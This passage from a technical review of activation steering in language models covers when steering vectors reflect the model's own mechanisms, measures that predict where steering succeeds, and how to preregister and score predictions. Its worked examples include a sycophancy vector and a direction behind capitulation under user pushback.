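- **A change to a computational state.** Write in a different value, vary the next operation, and check whether each resulting state is the one that the rule predicts.

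Most steering experiments provide evidence only that steering can control later computation. The requirement for a computational state is very hard to meet, because nobody knows an update rule for something like sycophancy. Among ordinary language tasks, Huang and colleagues' copying experiment comes closest to meeting it. The expected answer depended on the names in the new sentence, so pushing the model towards one particular name would not have worked.

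### Steering at natural strength

Without an update rule, researchers can still test whether steering recreates what the model does on its own. Shih and colleagues did this with function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For English-to-Spanish translation, a correct prompt paired words with their translations, such as "dog" with "perro", and a shuffled prompt mismatched the same words. Adding the function vector during the shuffled run should restore performance on the task.

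If the vector recreates the state that the model reaches on a correct prompt, then copying the activation from the correct run into the shuffled run should restore the task, and so should adding the vector scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two runs. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B for changing present-tense verbs to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B for translation, with 64 new prompts each. The table shows the average gain in the margin as a percentage of the gain from copying in the correct run's final-token activations after every remaining layer.

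| Intervention at the final token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, one layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector, full strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random direction, same length | 17.5 | −31.6 |

Both predictions failed. At full strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to a natural length, they had almost no effect. Qwen's vector was also not specific to its task, since the translation vector worked at least as well.

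These results are strong evidence against the idea that the vectors recreate the model's natural activation at that layer and token, but they do not show that the model never uses these directions. The attention heads that supplied the vectors are all in later layers than those where the researchers added the vectors. In an ordinary run, the final token may not yet have received the task information at the earlier layer, in which case copying its activation from there would not help. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task state could be at other tokens, spread over several activations, or constructed later.

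The effect also depended partly on the wording of the answers. When the researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, unsteered Qwen followed the assignment 93 percent of the time, but swapping the labels did not reverse the steering effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found a similar dependence on format. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A function vector may therefore represent a task in a particular format, even when it reliably makes the model perform that task.

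### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Researchers can also break down the steering vector and check whether it contains the concept. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each feature by the text that activates it. If a vector for "chemistry" represents chemistry, the chemistry feature should be prominent in its decomposition.

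In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this for 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from the analytical methods seemed to align better with the dictionary, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax.

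This is a clear failure for the claim that steering vectors match the labelled features in this dictionary. Whether the fault lies with the vectors or the dictionary is harder to say. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that a standard decomposition can be almost meaningless. A sparse autoencoder computes the strength of its features as

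f(a) = σ(Wa + b)

where a is the input, W and b are learned weights and constants, and σ sets negative values to zero or near it. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so Wa is small and b largely determines the result. Mayne and colleagues decomposed a corrigibility vector for the same Gemma model and got a top feature with a strength of 95.0. When they decomposed a vector of all zeros, the same feature came top with a strength of 89.1.

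Lengthening the vector does not solve this, because b offsets a large component that ordinary activations share, and subtracting one average from another removes that component. The autoencoder also cannot represent a vector that works by suppressing a feature. About half of the features active on the corrigibility prompts were stronger on the negative examples, so they should have contributed negatively to the difference, but the autoencoder set their contributions to zero.

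These problems could explain a low recovery rate, but not all of Shukla's result. The angle between a steering vector and a feature's direction does not depend on b, so near-perpendicular vectors are a more serious problem for the representation claim. Even then, the dictionary might mislabel a feature or split one concept across many features.

A useful check would be to run the same test on ordinary activations from text about each concept. If the matching feature rarely appears there either, the test provides little evidence about steering vectors. If the feature appears reliably, the dictionary and its labels are probably good enough, and its absence from the vector is evidence against the representation claim. Mayne and colleagues also suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately before subtracting them, which allows negative contributions and keeps the inputs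 within their normal range. Neither check affects the control claim, because a vector can change behaviour even if no one can identify its components.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering tests whether a push along a direction is sufficient to change the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour in ordinary runs. A basic check of the mechanism claim therefore uses both, first steering along the direction and then projecting it out of unsteered runs to see whether the behaviour changes. In the example at the start of this section, steering along y flipped the answer but removing y barely changed the margin, so this check would correctly reject the claim that the model relies on y.

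Since setting the component along v to zero is not always neutral, a gentler version of ablation replaces it with its average:

h′ = h + (μ − h·v)v

where v has length 1 and μ is the average of h·v over ordinary cases. This removes the differences between cases but keeps the usual level.

Ablation can also fail because the steering vector mixes a direction that drives the behaviour with one that doesn't. Suppose x drives refusal and y is the formality of the request, and a researcher computes v = (0.6, 0.8) from examples that happened to differ in formality as well as refusal. Steering by 5 along v raises x by 3, which is enough to cause a refusal. But if a new request has activation h = (2, 0), setting the component along v to zero gives (1.28, −0.96), which leaves 64 percent of x in place, so the model may still refuse. This result is evidence that v is not the direction that drives refusal,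 even though v overlaps with it.

Supporters of the mechanism claim have a better reply, which is that models may store the same information more than once, for example at several layers or tokens. In Jiang's example of a duplicated value, later layers used only one copy, but they may also use both. Suppose a later layer computes

output = min(3, a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are copies of the same signal and both equal 3. The output is 3. Removing a₁ leaves it at 3, because a₂ is enough. Changing a₁ to −3, a value it might have in opposite cases, lowers the output to 0. Steering works and ablation does nothing, just as for an unused direction, but here the model uses both copies.

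Shih and colleagues found something like this in the D₈ version of their task, where they ablated connections between tokens instead of directions. They measured, as a difference between two proportions, how much more strongly the next state followed the edited value than the original one. Blocking one connection at layer 23 reduced this difference by only 0.07 on its own, but by a further 0.26 when three other connections were already blocked. All four together accounted for about two thirds of the effect, far more than most random sets of four. In the Q₈ version, blocking a single connection at layer 22 removed 94 percent of the effect. Testing only single connections would therefore have badly understated what the model was using for D₈, though not for Q₈.

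Because of redundancy, one failed ablation isn't decisive, but redundancy could also be used to excuse any failure. Anyone who cites it therefore has to say in advance where else the model represents the property, and predict that removing those representations together will reduce the behaviour more than removing the same number of random components. If the joint ablation also does nothing, and new probes can no longer detect the property, redundancy doesn't explain the result.

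## The case that steering works under conditions measurable in advance

Steering towards a given answer can succeed at one layer and fail at another. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" when the right answer was "London". Adding a difference-of-means vector at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, did not change the completion.

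According to the third view, steering's successes and failures both have causes that a researcher can measure before steering. The claim worth testing therefore specifies the direction, layer, dose and state of the inputs, and roughly how much steering will change the margin under those conditions. This is easier to refute than the claim that steering works, because it is wrong if steering does nothing where the conditions hold or works just as well where they don't. But a researcher who picks the conditions after seeing the results can explain any result, so it matters a great deal what the researcher fixed beforehand.

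### Reading the answer at an intermediate layer

Billa calls the main diagnostic the Linear Accessibility Profile. It builds on the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that shows which token a model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Normally, a model rescales its final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can apply the same conversion at any layer:

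logits at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the activation, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the unembedding matrix. For a set of prompts with known one-token answers, the accessibility at layer ℓ is

A(ℓ) = (prompts where the correct answer has the highest logit at layer ℓ) / (all prompts)

For simple arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, such as "2 + 5 =", A(ℓ) was zero up to layer 19, 0.26 at layer 21, 0.69 at layer 23 and 0.57 at layer 25, the last layer. The peak accessibility is therefore 0.69, and calculating it requires no training or steering.

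Billa compared this peak with the effect of steering for 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. For each family, Billa computed a vector pointing from one answer to the other, added it on prompts where the first answer was correct, and recorded the largest rise in the other answer's probability at any layer. Families with higher peaks were mostly easier to steer. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

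Part of this agreement comes from concepts at the bottom of both rankings, whose accessibility and steering effect are both close to zero. When Billa kept only concepts with a peak above 0.1, leaving 9 to 14 per model, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The measure is good at identifying concepts that will not steer, but its ability to rank the rest depends on the model. It also seems to need uniform prompts. Across families that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

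Billa also trained a small neural network to adjust each activation before converting it to logits. Comparing the two methods gives three regimes.

| Network recovers the answer | Direct conversion recovers the answer | Expected result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No method works, because the information isn't there yet |
| Yes | No | Difference-of-means steering fails, but nonlinear methods might work |
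| Yes | Yes | Difference-of-means steering works |

Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" are an example of the middle regime. The network recovered the next item for most prompts from layer 1 onward, but direct conversion didn't reach a tenth of them until layer 19, and steering at layer 13 had no effect. It is less clear that the model had the answer at layer 1, because the network has about 2.4 million parameters and may have learned to continue the sequences itself. Hewitt and Liang found this problem with flexible probes. Billa leaves testing whether nonlinear methods succeed in this regime to future work.

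Linear probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering works. Billa's probes were over 93 percent accurate at every layer, but steering sequences at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. So requiring a minimum probe accuracy is a weak condition on its own. Selecting by accessibility led to much better layers, but so did always steering at the second-last layer. Among five families in Gemma, that rule gave the same result for three, 0.120 instead of 0.130 for arithmetic, and 0.066 instead of 0.084 for geography.

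This near-tie suggests that accessibility can support only limited claims. Accessibility is high only in late layers, where the activation is already close to a form the model converts directly into the answer. Steering there may do little more than raise one token's logit, which Shih and colleagues would classify as a direct effect on the output.

### How much of a push points the right way

Steering can also work at much earlier layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models for truthfulness and sentiment less than halfway through their layers. They built a series of directions running from a probe, which accounts for variation in activations within each class, to the difference of means, which ignores it. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

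To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose a steering strength for each one so that all had the same side effect, measured as the average KL divergence in next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. They therefore steered more strongly along directions that changed these predictions less at a given strength.

A simple rule predicts how the steering effect should vary along the series. Let u be the unit vector along the difference of means and w another unit vector at an angle θ to it. Then

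w = (cos θ)u + (sin θ)n

where n is perpendicular to u. Assume that the behaviour responds only to movement along u, by an amount q per unit. A push of strength a_w along w moves the activation by a_w cos θ along u, so the two effects are

effect(w) = q · a_w cos θ

effect(u) = q · a_u

and dividing one by the other removes the unknown q:

effect(w) / effect(u) = (a_w / a_u) cos θ

At the probe end of the series, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and with the side effect held fixed, the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the rule predicts 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35 times the effect of the difference of means, so an excellent probe can be a weak steering vector.

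The table shows predicted and measured effects as a share of the effect of the difference of means, along with the correlation between the two curves over all 14 directions.

| Concept and model | Near the best probe, predicted | Measured | Closer to the difference of means, predicted | Measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
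| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 0.92 |

The correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 make the rule look more accurate than it is, because neighbouring directions in the series are similar and both curves equal 1 at the difference of means by definition. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale. In Gemma, the measured effects in the table are between 1.5 and 2 times the predicted effects. For truthfulness in Llama, the direction near the best probe had little more than half the predicted effect.

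Sadeghi and Becker trace the error in Gemma to a large component of the difference of means that neither separates the classes nor steers. The rule's accuracy depends on how well the difference of means isolates what drives the behaviour. For example, suppose the difference of means is (3, 4) but only the first entry affects behaviour. The direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the difference of means, so the rule predicts that it will have 60 percent of the effect at equal strength. But a unit push along (1, 0) changes the first entry by 1, while a unit push along the difference of means changes it by 0.6, so the effect of (1, 0) is actually 167 percent of the effect of the difference of means.

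### Separation and agreement in the training examples

The examples used to compute a steering vector give some indication of how well it isolates the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for such signs in 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction. The discriminability index, d′, measures this separation:

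d′ = (m⁺ − m⁻) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 3 and 1, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 1 when both are 2.

Steering was also more reliable when the training pairs agreed on the direction. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.6 with that average. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the same average, but their cosines are 0.95. Both sets give the same steering vector, so a low agreement score suggests a problem with the concept. If its examples point in such different directions, a single vector may not capture what they have in common.

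Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on 38 datasets and six models. They used half of each dataset to compute the vector and the measures, and the other half to find how much the margin rose per unit of steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two classes. It correlated with the steering effect at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and at 0.74 across all models after they controlled for layer. Directional agreement did almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. Vector length could partly explain the result for the signal-to-noise ratio, because a longer vector raises the ratio and may also steer more strongly at the same multiplier, but directional agreement does not depend on length.

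Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations in which they knew the feature's true direction. In the simulation, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. This is a plausible explanation for the pattern in real models, although the simulation doesn't include later layers, which may or may not use the feature. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

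In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues found that d′ identified the best steering layer in Gemma-2-9B-IT on five multiple-choice datasets. On datasets with a high d′, the position of a generated token's activation along the steering direction also predicted whether steering would succeed on that example.

### Why the same vector can fail on the next input

An input can resist steering even when the vector works well on average. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by following a small push through to the output. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of tokens associated with it. If the push changes the logit of token i by Δz_i, its probability changes by approximately

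Δp_i ≈ p_i(Δz_i − m)

where p_i is the token's original probability and m is the average logit change, weighted by probability. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between the logit changes and a variable that is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in concept probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

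Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes, which shows how much the push affects the output in any way at all. Alignment is the correlation, which shows whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. Responsiveness is the standard deviation of the 0–1 variable, and it depends only on the concept's current probability P:

responsiveness = √(P(1 − P))

A small change in a token's logit changes its probability P most when P = 0.5 and very little when P is near 0 or 1, so steering has less effect on probability when the baseline is saturated. Suppose steering raises the logit of a concept's only token by 0.2 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The token's probability rises by about 0.05 if it started at 0.5, but by about 0.002 if it started at 0.01.

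Shafran and Geva measured the three factors for 50 concepts in four models, using 16,000 passages of ordinary text, and then steered the models. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness by 95 percent. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. For very small pushes, the effect mathematically equals the product of the three factors, so the experiment mostly shows that this approximation is still useful at the steering strengths used in practice. Because a researcher can calculate all three factors without steering, the approximation can help predict the effect in advance.

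The conditions also have to specify the input. In most of the models, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction that promotes a concept in chat may therefore need to be tested again when the model acts as an agent.

The experiment led to better steering vectors when Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. The median steering score rose by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. But a steering effect is weaker confirmation of these probes, because the researchers had already restricted them to directions that affect the output.

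### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Researchers can also predict the outcome of steering soon after it begins. To study this, Fan and colleagues built the ASTEER dataset, which contains 1.42 million steered responses to 50 prompts and covers all 150 of their concepts. Another language model judged whether the steering was too weak to produce the concept, successful, or so strong that it made the response incoherent. The researchers excluded cases where the model already expressed the concept without steering.

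Their classifier compares activations from up to the first six steered tokens with activations from an unsteered run on the same text. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines the share of each outcome's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that outcome that are right, and gives the three outcomes equal weight. For difference-of-means vectors, the score was about 0.8 on new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and about 0.72 on 30 concepts it had never seen. For probe vectors, the score on new concepts was between 0.65 and 0.69.

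The classifier recognised incoherent responses most reliably, but it mistook between 20 and 37 percent of successes for steering that was too weak. It still shortened the search for a working dose. Trying up to 20 of its most promising doses achieved about 98 percent of the success rate of trying every dose, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. However, the classifier needs tokens from a steered run, so it can predict whether an attempt will succeed but cannot identify a condition that held before steering began.

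### Which of these are forecasts

To forecast the result of steering from a measurement, a researcher must both take the measurement and fix the rule that turns it into a prediction before steering the model.

| Predictor | What researchers need first | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak accessibility | Unsteered activations | Set thresholds on three models, then checked them on two larger ones |
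| Cosine rule | Side effects of each direction and one steering effect | Compared it with steering in the same models and concepts |
| Separation and agreement | Activations for the training examples | Correlated them with measured steering effects |
| Capacity, responsiveness and alignment | How sensitive the unsteered output is to small changes | Set cut-offs for high and low on some passages and applied them to others |
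| ASTEER classifier | Results for other concepts and the first steered tokens | Predicted outcomes for 30 new concepts |

The correlations for separation and agreement and the cosine rule all describe steering results that the researchers already had. The ASTEER classifier comes closer to a forecast, since its training did not include the concepts in its hardest test. Billa's thresholds also come closer. Billa predicts that steering will have a negligible effect if peak accessibility is below 0.05 and will probably be viable if it is above 0.1, but doesn't define how large an effect counts as viable. The 12 concepts above 0.1 in Gemma-2-2B had gains ranging from 0.006 to 0.198, so the number that the rule got right is a matter of judgement.

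The clearest forecasts come from Sadeghi and Becker, who fixed several hypotheses and pass criteria before their experiments, though the cosine rule was not one of them. They predicted that the best steering directions would lie closer to the difference of means than the best probes do. This held in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when they varied the layer. They also predicted that some direction in between would steer at least 10 percent better than the difference of means. This failed for truthfulness in all three models, where the largest gain was 9.6 percent. It held for sentiment, with gains of 27 to 56 percent, but only Qwen still passed when they used the same texts for probing and steering.

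Sadeghi and Becker tested a further prediction, that steering towards "unknown" would turn a larger share of uncertain errors than of confident ones into "I don't know". They asked each of three models factual questions, allowed it to answer "I don't know", and sampled five more answers to each question. They classed a wrong answer as uncertain if at most two of the samples repeated it, and as confident if at least four did. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points for uncertain errors in the three models, compared with 5, 4 and 2 for confident ones.

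This result supports the conditional view, but a random direction with the same side effect also changed uncertain errors more than confident ones. It raised "I don't know" answers to the uncertain questions by 7, 9 and 1 points. Uncertainty therefore partly predicts how easily steering in any direction can change an answer, and only the part of the effect that exceeds the random direction's is evidence about the "unknown" direction.

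### From a pattern across concepts to a claim about one

A correlation across concepts is weak evidence about any one of them. In Gemma-2-2B, the concept of even and odd numbers had a peak accessibility of 0.27, higher than most, but steering barely affected it. When Billa converted its steering vector into logits, the word "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens. That check was specific to the vector, so it could explain a failure that the correlation did not predict.

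Even an accurate forecast for a single concept may support only the control claim. In the earlier example, where the margin was m = x + 0.1y, a rule could predict exactly that a push of −30 along y lowers the margin by 3, even though the model hardly depends on y. A successful forecast also doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

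To support a mechanism claim, researchers could use the same kind of measurement to forecast the result of ablation. With g as the margin's sensitivity to each entry of the activation, replacing the component along v with its average μ should change the margin by about

Δmargin ≈ (μ − h·v)(v·g)

The first factor is how far this input is from the average along v, and the second is how strongly the margin responds to v. In the example, a typical true statement has x = 2 and y = 0.1, and both average zero over true and false statements. The forecast change in the margin is −2 for removing x and −0.01 for removing y, and x is indeed the entry that matters. If such forecasts matched the measured changes across inputs, and ablating random directions had much less effect, that would be evidence that the model uses this particular direction in ordinary runs.

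Redundancy can still make the forecast wrong. In the earlier example, where the output was min(3, a₁ + a₂) and both copies equalled 3, a small change to either copy has no effect, so the formula correctly predicts that removing one will do nothing. It also predicts that removing both will do nothing, but the output falls from 3 to 0. Forecasting a joint ablation therefore requires changes large enough that one copy no longer makes up for the other.

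## How predictions are fixed before the data and scored afterwards

A registered prediction can count against a claim only if nobody can change it after seeing the results. So the researcher has to fix the direction, layer, dose and measure in advance, along with the acceptable baseline, the controls, the exclusions, and the results that would count as a pass, a failure or neither.

The table gives a full prediction for an invented study. The claim is that a direction v controls whether a model agrees with users' false statements, rather than how readily it agrees in general.

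| Part | What the researcher registers |
|---|---|
| Direction | Difference of means between 200 geography questions where the model agreed with a user's false statement and 200 where it disagreed, rescaled to length 1 |
| Site | Output of layer 14, at the last token of the prompt |
| Dose | Subtract two standard deviations of ordinary activations along v |
| Test cases | 300 new geography questions, each with one true and one false statement |
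| Baseline range | Without steering, the model agrees with 20 to 80 percent of the false statements |
| Sign and size | The margin of "Yes" over "No" falls by at least 0.5 on false statements and by less than 0.25 on true ones |
| Controls | v lowers the margin on false statements more than at least 95 of 100 random directions at the same site and dose |
| Exclusions | Questions where "Yes" and "No" together have less than half the probability before steering |
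| Pass | Both 95 percent intervals lie entirely on the predicted side of their thresholds, and v beats the controls |
| Failure | Either interval lies entirely on the wrong side, or six or more random directions do as well as v |
| No verdict | The baseline is out of range, or fewer than 200 questions remain |

Any other result is inconclusive. The exclusions depend only on unsteered runs, so steering cannot affect which questions remain. The baseline range guards against floor effects.

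Suppose steering lowers the margin by 0.8 on false statements, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.0, and no random direction lowers it as much. A researcher who had predicted only "less sycophancy" would report a success. But if the margin on true statements also falls by 0.7, with an interval of 0.5 to 0.9, the registered prediction fails. This can easily happen. Buchan (2026) found in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* that a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B-Instruct also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round.

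It also helps to decide in advance what an unwelcome result will mean. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) stated the consequences of null and adverse results before each paid experiment, and two of those results then occurred. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, set in advance a numerical pass mark for every prediction about each model.

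### A registered study of capitulation under pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They had found no usable direction in two small models, so they tested whether one appears in larger models. Before collecting any data, they committed six hypotheses, the pass criteria and the order of the experiments to a repository that is now public. They tested eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had named four of these in the registration, and they treat results from the other four as exploratory.

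The task used 568 trivia questions. The model answered, the user pushed back, and the model replied again. There were four types of pushback, each with five wordings: plain doubt, citing an authority, sounding upset, and appealing to what other people think. Another language model graded the replies and agreed with one of the researchers on 81 percent of a sample of 200. A "flip" was a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a "hold" was a correct answer that the model kept after the pushback.

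For each question that produced both outcomes, Aamir and Bin Adil subtracted the average hold activation from the average flip activation, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing outcomes within a question keeps the direction from just separating hard questions from easy ones. To measure AUROC, they left out one question at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and used it to score the one left out.

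A direction passed their gate if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold from a shuffled-label null. To set that threshold, they shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times, then added two standard deviations to the mean of the resulting AUROCs. For example, if the shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold would be 0.58.

The table shows the results and how much the flip rate changed when they later ablated the direction, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals.

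| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate | Change in flips after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail | Not reported |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail | Not reported |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass | Postponed |
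| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail | Not reported |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail | Not reported |
| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to find a direction separating prompts with pushback from prompts without it. Its AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, so the failures did not come from broken code. But these prompts are easy to separate because their text differs, so the result doesn't show that the procedure could find a weak direction, especially from the 17 questions available for the smallest model.

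Every model below 7 billion parameters failed and every larger one passed. But seven of the eight models beat their shuffled-label threshold, so most of the smaller ones still had a weak signal. Llama 8B's pass is fragile because its AUROC was only 0.010 above the pass mark, each AUROC comes from the model's best layer, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the pushback. Each question appeared only once with each type of pushback, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types of pushback. In Qwen 7B, 57 percent of attention heads in the first layer exceeded their own shuffled-label thresholds, although these heads act too early to encode whether the model will give in. In a later, unregistered check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each type of pushback. The cosines between these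 directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen 7B, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation.

One registered behavioural prediction clearly failed. Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that, in every model, pushback would turn correct answers wrong at a higher rate than it turned wrong answers right. The two rates were 17.9 and 3.6 percent in Qwen 0.5B, as predicted, but 18.3 and 19.4 percent in Qwen 7B, and 15.1 and 22.9 percent in Qwen 14B. The wrong-to-right rates come from at most 224 replies per model, so the researchers conclude only that the gap disappears in larger models, not that it reverses.

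Aamir and Bin Adil logged six deviations from the plan. Most were harmless or made the tests stricter, but one matters for the main conclusion. The plan required an ablation in Qwen 14B because that model had passed the gate, but they postponed it under a registered spending limit. Some wordings also led models to object to the premise, for instance by replying that they have no friends, instead of reconsidering the answer. They kept these wordings and added a second round of grading for such replies, which left the flip counts unchanged.

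### Testing the conclusion about probe quality

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction at every layer and compared flip rates on held-out questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without the ablation. In Qwen 7B, the flip rate fell by about a quarter, from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. The intervals for the other two comparisons included zero. They conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction has a causal effect.

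The three results give only weak support for this, because one interval can exclude zero and another include it without the effects being clearly different. A 95 percent interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so

SE ≈ (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92

This gives standard errors of about 1.8 points for Qwen 7B, 2.0 for Qwen 1.5B and 1.7 for Llama 8B. If the estimates are independent and roughly normal, the comparisons are

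Qwen 7B and Qwen 1.5B: (−4.8 + 2.1) / √(1.8² + 2.0²) = −2.7 / 2.7 = −1.0

Qwen 7B and Llama 8B: (−4.8 − 1.4) / √(1.8² + 1.7²) = −6.2 / 2.5 = −2.5

The direction that passed comfortably and the one that failed the gate therefore differ by about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The difference from Llama 8B is more convincing, but that model also belongs to another family, and 13 percent of its replies in the ablation software degenerated into repetition whether or not the direction was removed.

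The estimated effects also don't follow the order of the AUROCs. They were −2.1 at an AUROC of 0.632, +1.4 at 0.710 and −4.8 at 0.778. If probe quality were irrelevant, the best of three probes would still have the largest effect one time in three. Billa's probes, which were over 93 percent accurate at layers where steering did almost nothing, are further evidence against a general rule. Aamir and Bin Adil decline to generalise a specific cut-off from three models.

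Their narrower claim, that this direction contributes to capitulation in Qwen 7B, has better support. But their negative control was a weaker direction in another model. Ablating random directions in Qwen 7B would test more directly whether removing any direction has the same effect.

A registered threshold for a meaningful effect would have made these results easier to score. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) used such a threshold to test whether a geometric measure of twisting is larger in planes built from a model's active features. A prediction was corroborated if the whole interval lay above the threshold, falsified if the whole interval lay below it, inconclusive if the interval straddled it, and undefined if the comparison could not be made. The main prediction was falsified, and the effect was in the opposite direction.

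Suppose Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that ablation would cut flips by at least 3 points. Under Richards's rule, the prediction would be falsified for Llama 8B and inconclusive for both Qwen models. With a threshold of 1 point, the prediction would be corroborated for Qwen 7B and inconclusive for the other two. The verdicts depend heavily on the threshold, so researchers have to fix it before anyone sees the intervals.

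A claim of no effect also needs a threshold. *study 2 registration exploring representational counterparts*, a plan posted on the forum LessWrong, includes an equivalence margin, a range within which an effect counts as negligible. The interval for Qwen 1.5B runs from −5.9 to +2.1, so we could conclude that ablation has no effect only if we counted a 5.9-point drop as negligible.

### How much a pass is worth

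A test is severe if a claim would probably fail it when the claim is wrong. The value of a pass therefore depends on how likely the same result would be under a rival explanation:

strength of a pass = P(pass if the mechanism is real) / P(pass if the rival is true)

If a pass is 90 percent likely under the mechanism and 60 percent likely under the rival, a pass favours the mechanism by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Someone who started out undecided would end up 60 percent confident in the mechanism. A failure would favour the rival by 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1. If a pass is instead only 10 percent likely under the rival, it favours the mechanism by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, and the same person would end up 90 percent confident. A failure would also count for more, favouring the rival by 9 to 1.

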